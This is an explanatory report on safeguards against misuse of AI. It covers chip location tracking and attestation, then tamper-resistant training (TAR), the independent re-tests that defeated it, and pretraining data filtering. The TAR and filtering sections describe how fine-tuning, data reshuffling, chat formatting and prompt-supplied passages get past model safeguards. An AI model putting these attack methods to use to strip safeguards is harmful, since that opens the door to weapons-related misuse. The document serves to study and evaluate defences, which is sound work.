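Nvidia already has free software, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where chips are. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It combines signal delay with operating data from the servers to estimate whether chips are at their authorised sites (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). The software covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold, and Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin.

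A smuggler won't install the software voluntarily, but if Nvidia knows which chips it sold to a neocloud, it can notice when some never report. The tool is therefore most useful for finding chips that go missing from honest or careless buyers, and for showing which data centres to inspect.

Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer what it is and what software it is running. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs the fingerprint with its secret key. If anyone has altered the firmware, the fingerprint won't match that of the approved version. Nvidia has offered attestation since the H100, mainly so that customers can confirm that a rented chip will keep their data private.

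That purpose involves a different adversary. A customer who rents a chip wants protection from the company that houses it, whereas under export controls the chip's owner may be the one trying to cheat, and may have months alone with the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys in Intel's case, by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip, but the attack shows how much harder it is to keep a secret from someone who owns the hardware.

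Physical tamper detection is meant to make it harder for smugglers to copy an AI chip's cryptographic key. Banks keep their keys in sealed modules that erase them if someone opens or drills through the case. A similar enclosure around an AI chip could erase its key before anyone could copy it. This remains a proposal for AI chips, and it would not help with chips already in use, because a software update cannot add an enclosure.

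Another proposal is to make chips run at full speed only while they hold a valid digital licence, which might last three months. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had failed its location checks. This would make a stolen chip much less valuable, but it would also let whoever issues the licences shut down a customer's data centre.

US export rules are a partial precedent for limiting how fast AI chips can connect to each other. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections hamper training more than they hamper ordinary use. The 2022 rules restricted chips partly by connection speed, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, and the US government banned the chip's export to China in 2023. A stricter proposal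 would let each chip connect at high speed only to a small, fixed group of others. A hospital could still run a model on such a group, but a developer couldn't combine many groups into a training cluster. No major chipmaker is known to sell AI chips restricted in this way.

### Objections to chip tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course do the tracking, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The launch of Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than Foster's account that Nvidia can do at least rough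 location checks on chips whose owners cooperate. It doesn't show whether the checks would work against an owner who tries to defeat them.

A more serious objection is that tracking could create new weaknesses. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building hidden access or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack them. This is a strong argument against expiring licences, because anyone who stole the licensing key or found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to disable thousands of machines at once. It is much weaker against a delay check, which only requires a chip to sign a number and needs no command to turn the chip off. Some risk remains, since any software that answers outside messages may contain flaws. A central record of where advanced chips are would also interest foreign spies.

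Opponents in the industry also expect to lose exports. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales by speeding up export approvals and opening new markets. They acknowledged that they would benefit from the law, but their argument is still plausible for a country such as Malaysia, where officials might approve a large order more readily if they could check on the chips afterwards. Some of the lost sales would also be to smugglers, which the law is meant to prevent.

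Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to an American company or government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Objections from other countries matter more than China's, because the policy is meant to keep the best chips out of China, and the American government also wants its allies to buy American chips, models and software as a package, as the Action Plan sets out.

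The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut down two models gives those allies a reason to worry about depending on American technology. Chipmakers could reassure them by publishing the code that answers the pings and leaving out any means of disabling the chip. Allied governments could also run the servers that measure the delay. These measures would be practical for location checks but much less so for expiring licences, which are meant to let someone else stop the chip.

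### What chip controls do for model security

Chip controls are most useful against the training of leading models, which takes tens of thousands of chips. They can also hinder someone who wants to alter a large model heavily, for instance by training it on a lot of new scientific material. They hardly affect someone who only wants to fine-tune away a model's refusals, which takes far less computing power.

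They do even less once a capable model runs on ordinary hardware. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, whereas the November rule on remote access applies only above the equivalent of several hundred H100s. A terrorist group seeking advice about a pathogen needs only one copy of a model and could run it on a chip bought legally in the United States, where an export law would not apply.

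The number of chips matters again if someone wants to run many copies. Suppose a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Alder, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, and wanted to run thousands of copies to search for flaws in American software. It would need a large data centre, and chip controls could make that slower and more expensive to build.

Attestation could also help protect the weights. Alder's developer could encrypt them before installing the model at a hospital, and release the decryption key only to a chip that proved it was running approved software. With a location check, the developer could also refuse the key to a chip outside the approved region. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it without the key or a way to break into the chip.

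This protection ends if anyone obtains a decrypted copy, and it does not help if the developer publishes the model's weights. The American government's Action Plan, which recommended exploring location checks, also encouraged open-weight models. For those models, any safeguard against misuse on a private machine has to be in the weights.

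## TAR: training a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is a training method meant to keep a model's safeguards working after someone fine-tunes the model to remove them. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates such an attack and adjusts the weights to make it less effective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's two senior authors, also led "Superintelligence Strategy". TAR was the first serious attempt to protect a large language model against a wide range of fine-tuning attacks. Other researchers soon found ways around it, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but their tests exposed problems that any later method must address.

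The project began in response to the failure of the safeguards on Meta's Llama 2. In the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024), the project's other senior author, recalls that Llama 2 resisted hostile prompts quite well. But users removed its safeguards with a few steps of fine-tuning, Mazeika thinks within a week of its release. Peter Henderson and colleagues had already trained a much smaller, older kind of language model to be hard to retrain for a harmful task. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted that method to a modern model, the model lost much of its general ability, and attackers still recovered a lot of what it was supposed to hide.

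### The attacker and the test

TAR is designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and can change any of them, but has limited computing power. In the published experiments, this usually means 500 steps of fine-tuning, each on a small batch of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attackers who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. They also leave out jailbreaks. The goal is what Rosati and colleagues call weak resistance, which means the safeguards only have to last until the attacker's budget runs out.

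The developer needs a model that is useful before the attack and safe after it. Measuring safety alone would be misleading, because a model whose weights had been overwritten with random numbers would be perfectly tamper-resistant but useless.

The main experiments measure safety with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Because a public test can't contain real instructions for a weapon, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. The writers also removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.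 The first version had 4,157 questions, but the release that Tamirisa and colleagues used has 3,668, including 1,273 about biosecurity. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. The multiple-choice format can also inflate scores. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a model can answer 405 of the biosecurity questions without seeing the question, presumably because the wrong options are easy to spot. A clever model that knew no virology could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

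### Hiding the knowledge, then rehearsing the attack

TAR has two phases, and the first installs an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a procedure called Random Mapping. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed list of random numbers and trains the model to represent the token with something close to that list whenever the text is dangerous. The model also keeps training on harmless text so that it still handles such text normally.

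The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions before the procedure and 27.3% afterwards, close to the score from random guessing. But fine-tuning attacks brought its average score back up to 61.6%.

The second phase is meant to prevent that recovery. It repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Copy the model's weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the biosecurity experiment, the simulated attacker trains on biology texts of the kind the model should forget, sometimes after a spell of harmless text.
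2. Stop at regular points along the way, for instance every four steps, and measure how the altered copy handles dangerous text that the simulated attacker hasn't used. One long attack thereby also serves as a series of shorter ones.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would have left the attacker worse off at those points.
4. Measure the original model on harmless text, and calculate which change would keep it working well there.
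5. Apply both changes to the original weights and throw the copy away.

Over the whole run, the developer simulates 48,000 steps of fine-tuning, about 96 times as many as in one real attack of 500 steps. This is practical for a model of this size, and Tamirisa and colleagues did it on eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. They acknowledge that larger models would need a more efficient procedure. They also found that lengthening the simulated attacks, from 8 steps up to 64, made the protection last further into a real attack.

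### The objective

The loop searches for weights that solve this problem:

min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for all the model's weights, and "min over θ" means choosing the weights that make the whole expression as small as possible.
- attack(θ) is the set of weights that the attacker ends up with after fine-tuning θ.
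- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous task.
- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- L_retain is low when the released model still does well on harmless text. It combines the usual error in predicting the next token with a penalty for letting the model's internal representations drift from what they were after the first phase.
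- λ_TR and λ_retain are weightings that set how much each goal counts. For biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

The first term measures the model's behavior after an attack, and the second measures it before. Ordinary safety training has no equivalent of the first term, so it doesn't favor a safeguard that lasts over one that disappears after ten steps of fine-tuning.

That term is hard to optimise. The developer needs to know how a small change in the original weights would affect the loss after the attack. By the chain rule, this is a product of two factors: how the attacked weights depend on the original ones, and how the loss depends on the attacked weights. Standard software computes the second factor easily, but computing the first would require tracing the effect of every original weight through up to 64 rounds of updates, which takes far too much memory for a model with billions of weights.

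Tamirisa and colleagues therefore write attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ), where attack′(θ) is the change that the attacker makes, and treat that change as if it were fixed. Raising an original weight by a tiny amount then raises the attacked weight by the same amount, so the first factor is 1. The developer can compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, at the attacked weights and use it to update the original ones. This approximation ignores how the attacker's change depends on the starting weights. For a model with a single weight and an attack of one plain gradient step of size η, the exact factor would be 1 − ηH, where H is the curvature of the attacker's loss. Replacing it with 1 causes little error when the step size and curvature are small, but the errors can build up over 64 steps.

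The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An attacker who fine-tunes a model is minimising its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The obvious defence, which Henderson and colleagues had used, is to maximise this cross-entropy, but it has no upper limit, so the training can become unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which it dropped and stayed low, so the defence would hardly hinder an attacker who kept fine-tuning.

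They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Suppose there were only four tokens. A model that gave 97% to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others would have a high cross-entropy of 4.6, but an entropy of only 0.17. If it gave each token 25%, its entropy would be 1.39, the highest possible with four tokens. Maximising entropy therefore pushes the model towards random guessing, rather than towards the confident wrong answers that maximising cross-entropy rewards.

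Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the entropy of its predictions can't exceed about 11.8. At that maximum, every token is equally likely, so the correct one has a probability of 1 in 128,256 and the attacker's loss is also about 11.8. An attacker can't bring the loss close to zero while the predictions stay that even. With this version of L_TR, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack overcame an earlier unlearning method in fewer than 20 steps. Mazeika called it "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models.

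### What TAR achieved on Llama 3

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks against the biosecurity safeguard and 24 against each of the other two. The attacks varied in data, step size, batch size and optimisation algorithm. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and left out the subjects related to each safeguard.

Across the 26 attacks, the protected model scored an average of 35.2% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Its general accuracy was 54.7%, down from 67.3%. Guessing earns 25% on both tests, so it is fairer to compare points above 25. In biosecurity, the undefended model scores 45.5 points above chance, and the average attacker ends up with 10.2, or about 22% of that. In general ability, the owner starts with 42.3 points above chance and loses 12.6, or about 30%. The last two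 columns of this table show the same calculation for the other subjects.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Above-chance knowledge left to the attacker | Above-chance general ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 22% | 30% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 9% | 27% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 17% | 17% |

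For comparison, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues developed alongside their test barely affected general accuracy, which was 65.8%. But after the attacks the model scored 64.9% on biosecurity, so the attacker recovered almost 90% of the above-chance knowledge. TAR was much more resistant to attack, but it made the model worse at other tasks.

A developer can choose a weaker safeguard that preserves more of the model's general ability. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general accuracy was 62.5% and the average score after attack was 39.9%. At this setting, the model loses about 11% of its above-chance general ability and the attacker keeps about 33% of the knowledge. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 nearly triples the loss of general ability and removes another third of the knowledge the attacker would have had without the safeguard.

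Individual attacks also varied widely around the averages. Eighteen of the 26 biosecurity attacks left the model at 30% or below, and the other eight took it to between 43% and 68%. The two most successful used a very common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attack that reaches 68% recovers about 95% of the undefended model's above-chance knowledge. Protection held up better in the other two subjects, where the best attacks reached 38% in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity, but those attacks still recovered more than half of the undefended model's above-chance knowledge.

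Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers can fix such weaknesses as they find them. An earlier version of TAR failed against attackers who mixed harmless and dangerous text. After the researchers added a similar attack to the rehearsals, the average score for that type of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can therefore train a model to resist an attack that the developer has thought of, but the developer of an open-weight model has to think of it before release.

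TAR worked much less well on refusals than on knowledge. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the protected model complied with 63.9% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Before that fine-tuning, it was less safe than ordinary Llama 3, complying with 31.4% of the requests compared with 14.7%.

Models protected with TAR could still learn harmless things reasonably well. Fine-tuning the biosecurity-protected model on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the dangerous questions rose by only two points. The TAR paper warns, though, that a user whose training data contains some of the forbidden material may get a model that performs badly at everything. If Alder's developer had used TAR, a hospital could safely train the model on billing records but might ruin it by training it on notes from its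 virology laboratory.

### What happened when others repeated the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a related defence from Rosati and colleagues. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Peter Henderson, whose earlier work TAR had built on. They tested the models that the developers had released, using only the kind of attack that the developers claimed each defence could stop.

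In their simplest experiment, Qi and colleagues reran three of the published attacks on TAR, five times each, shuffling the training examples anew for each run. Fine-tuning normally includes this shuffling, so two runs with identical settings use the examples in a different order and end with slightly different weights. The original tests had lacked most of this variation. The published scores fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, so the original experiments were not wrong, but for all three attacks the best of the five runs scored more than 60% on the biosecurity questions. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT thesis (Zhang, 2025), likewise found that the same attack could succeed on one run and fail on another.

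This kind of luck helps the attacker, who can try again and keep the best result. If a single attempt had a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Each attempt also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate around 10^18 arithmetic operations, which is roughly an hour on a single H100.

They also looked into why TAR stopped some attacks. In those runs the first few updates were enormous, and they suspect that this damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer anything. When they chose common training settings that keep the early updates small, the attacker's loss fell smoothly and most of the knowledge came back, without noticeably more resources. Tamirisa and colleagues had picked entropy to avoid a defence that works only in the opening steps, but if this explanation is right, TAR is still such a defence. Their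 own results hint at this, because wherever TAR kept the biosecurity score low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was low too. The attacker had wrecked the model rather than run into a lasting safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model's usefulness is the attacker's problem, but that holds only as long as the attacker doesn't know how to avoid the damage.

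Qi and colleagues also tested whether the TAR model had lost the knowledge by fine-tuning it only on text that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone. Its biosecurity score still largely recovered, which shouldn't have happened if the knowledge were gone. The evidence is slightly weaker because this text came from a collection that the TAR team had filtered for relevance to biology. But RepNoise gave the same result with 100 harmless examples unrelated to the harmful requests it was meant to block. Both defences seem to have made the information hard to reach without removing it.

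An attacker could get around the safeguards of the first TAR model its developers released without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the test's standard format, but more than 45% when they asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read the answers out of its full replies.

The second released model no longer had this weakness, but it had become useless for much ordinary work. Asked "What is microbiology?" and other elementary questions, it often produced gibberish. Qi and colleagues ran it through a wider range of tests than the original paper had used:

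| Test | Llama 3, undefended | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, first test | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second test | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The first row is close to the figure Tamirisa and colleagues reported, and it is by far the most favorable to TAR. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank four letters, whereas a mathematics problem requires it to write several coherent sentences. The estimate that TAR removes 30% of a model's above-chance general ability is therefore much too low. The last two rows show that protecting one kind of knowledge also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

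Qi and colleagues also object to the averages. In the first version of the paper, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations of one method on one dataset, and only two used the low-compute form of fine-tuning that worked best. The average therefore depended on how many similar attacks the developers happened to include. They suggest burglary ratings for safes as a model. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or a better drill. For a terrorist group that wants a pathogen, the relevant figure is the model's score after the most effective attack the group could carry out.

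### How the authors responded

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings and changed their paper. They concluded that a mistake in their data had made the model vulnerable to chat formatting. The harmless text meant to preserve the model's abilities contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same settings, including the second model in the table above. They attributed the missing variation between runs to a fault in widely used software, which had overridden their choice of shuffling. As a result, the attacks in their tests had presented the examples in orders already used during training.

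Once the fault was corrected, they confirmed that protection varied from run to run in attacks of 1,000 steps but remained consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks. They reran each experiment three times at 500 steps and narrowed their claim. In the preprint of the same title (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), they had written that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", citing attacks of up to 5,000 steps and an average biosecurity score of 31.3%. The published version changes "thousands" to "hundreds" and gives the score as 35.2%. Its abstract says that progress on tamper resistance is possible, where the preprint's called it "a tractable problem".

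The narrower claim is partly a fair answer. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, twice as many as the published paper mainly relies on, so their repeated runs don't by themselves refute it. But the most successful attack in the published paper, which reached 68%, took only 500 steps. The claim therefore holds for most of the attacks in the paper but fails against an attacker who chooses that one.

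In another independent test, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared several unlearning methods under very short attacks, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Only TAR resisted them, with just one attack in nine raising its biosecurity score by more than ten points. The paper still calls this robustness "unremarkable" because the model was so poor at everything else. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that TAR-style safeguards on newer models also weaken under simple methods that need no fine-tuning, though less than the other safeguards tested.

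Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance should supplement other measures. Even as a supplement, it would have to have far smaller drawbacks for the model's owner than TAR did. The finding that the knowledge was still in the weights also suggests leaving dangerous material out of the training data instead, so that the model never learns it.

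## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering means removing texts about a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether this makes open-weight models harder to tamper with. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. But O'Brien (2026) now considers filtering alone insufficient, because attackers can fine-tune the missing knowledge back in or put it in the prompt.

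### Hidden and absent knowledge

Refusal training and unlearning make a model's knowledge harder to reach but leave it in the weights, so an attacker can restore access by fine-tuning on a little data. If the training data never contained that knowledge, the attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch. That takes more computation and, above all, documents that contain it.

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text can help show whether knowledge is absent or only hidden. An encyclopedia article about a football club can't teach virology, so if the model's virology scores rise afterwards, the knowledge was probably already there. Qi and colleagues used similar tests to show that TAR and RepNoise had only hidden what they were meant to remove. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its filtered models on Wikipedia articles, and their scores on dangerous biology didn't change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard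 the paper applied to finished models for comparison, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

### How the filter works

The filter runs a fast keyword search on every document, then uses a slower program to examine the documents that the search flags.

The team made the keyword list by having a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Li and colleagues had collected these documents alongside WMDP, their test of weapons-related knowledge. The search flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents were not flagged, so the second stage had to examine only the rest.

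The second stage is meant to separate, for example, a paper on making a virus more infectious from a news story about flu vaccines. The team fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT, on 198,184 labelled documents to make this distinction. The model estimates the probability that each flagged document contains unwanted material, and the filter removes the document if that probability is above a set threshold.

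The team compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. In the main training data, both removed every document flagged by the keyword search, or 8.42% of the total. They differed in annealing, the last part of pretraining, when developers use more specialised and higher-quality text. The strong filter again removed everything the keywords flagged, 9.36% of the annealing documents. In the weak filter, ModernBERT checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The team preferred to remove too much, because a missed document could teach the model what they wanted to keep out.

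Running ModernBERT took 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them during annealing. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to reach the same total as the unfiltered model.

### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers of a finished model. The developer trains these weights to leave the model's internal representations unchanged for harmless text and to make them orthogonal to the original ones for dangerous text. Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3), where 12 − 12 = 0. Because of this change, the later layers no longer receive the pattern they need to produce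 a dangerous answer.

The team chose circuit breaking because it had resisted tampering best in earlier tests. They left out TAR, which they considered too expensive and too damaging to the model's other abilities. This table shows how the two defences compared:

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on biology text | Mostly holds | Fails much sooner |
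| 16 solved examples in the prompt | Partly holds | Holds better |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning combined with such a passage | Fails | Fails |

The longest fine-tuning attacks used about 305 million tokens of biology text and ran for up to 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as the attacks the published TAR paper mainly relies on. In a 2025 summary, O'Brien wrote that the filtered models' scores could rise under this attack but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Casper's statement in a University of Oxford news release that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" is therefore too strong.

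The attack is also cheap. It uses 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of what the model was originally trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run takes about 10 hours on a single H200, a successor to the H100, and costs around $50. They conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien wrote that the scores were still well below the unfiltered model's at the end of the run. If so, a full reversal would take a longer attack than the one they priced, but even an attack ten times as long would cost about $500.

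*Deep Ignorance* accepts that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. It predicts that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting the data. Assembling good training documents might take tens of thousands of dollars and the help of experts, and truly dangerous documents would be harder to find than the ones in the experiment. This would deter an amateur more than a state laboratory that already has such documents.

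Deep Ignorance found no loss of general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on questions from 53 subjects outside the filtered area, on common-sense reasoning and on predicting the last word of a passage. None of these tests requires a long answer, and TAR harmed performance most on tasks that do. Similar damage seems less likely here because the filtered models went through ordinary pretraining, with no step that disrupts their internal signals.

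### What proxy knowledge can show

Like the TAR experiments, the study used WMDP's biology questions as a stand-in for weapons instructions, because a public test of real instructions would spread them. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the team dropped the 405 that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored close to chance on that set.

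A low score means that a model lacks certain facts, but the model might still help someone making a weapon with planning or with a failed experiment. The test also suited the filter unusually well, because the keywords came from documents that Li and colleagues had collected on the same subjects as the questions. A developer filtering for real hazards would first have to decide which biology is hazardous, and would probably have no such collection.

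Readers of O'Brien's summary also objected that a capable model could work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology. The experiment can't settle this because the team stopped improving the unfiltered model once it scored about 50% on the standard test, and that model was much weaker than the best models of its size.

Evidence from biological models is mixed on whether leaving out data keeps a model from learning what the data would have taught it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple predictor, trained on Evo 2's internal signals with only 37 examples, predicted the virulence of influenza strains 77% better than a general-purpose language model did. This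 suggests that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from the remaining data. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed some families of viruses from a model's training data, performance on those families fell and performance on the others barely changed. If the model could easily have inferred one family from another, performance on the removed families should have fallen less.

### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

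Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages itself.

Circuit breaking complements data filtering because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks. They still failed when the team both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstract, which an attacker with the weights can easily do.

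In 2025 the team played down this weakness, arguing that someone who could find the right passage would gain little from having a model read it. O'Brien now thinks that argument focused too much on the chatbots of the time. By autumn 2026 O'Brien was using AI agents around the clock to automate experiments, and wrote, "I know how to code, yet I still get tremendous uplift". A biologist with the right papers could benefit from an agent that plans experiments and finds mistakes, even if the agent had learned no virology in training.

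The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success by training against the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Adding ordinary unlearning after pretraining raised this to 150,000 tokens, and their method raised it to 2.09 million, which is still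 only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

Those figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they are for an ability that is easier to restore. Predicting medical text depends partly on style and common vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas the WMDP questions require particular facts. The models were also smaller. The amount of training needed to undo filtering therefore depends heavily on what the attacker needs the model to do.

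### Facts, skills and legitimate research

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The paper suggests this may be because being abusive, or complying with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge, so there are no particular documents to remove.

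Programming poses a different difficulty, because finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. It was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

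Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to want it. If the developer of Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, had filtered out virology, a virus laboratory would have needed another model. Training a filtered version for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted scientists would mean paying for pretraining twice.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a possible solution called GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. GRAM adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology changes only the virology group, not the general-purpose weights. The developer can delete that group before publishing the model and keep the complete version for vetted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions. In experiments with models of 50 million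 to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the training data, including at resisting fine-tuning. Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

The developer of a closed model has a simpler option. It can train the model on filtered data and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. The model's ability to use facts from its prompt, a weakness in an open-weight model, is useful here because it lets the model draw on those papers.

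### Later experiments and use by developers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in other capabilities. The score's margin above chance fell by a third. This supports the claim that filtering can be selective, but the model scored only a little above chance even without filtering, and the researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could undo the effect.

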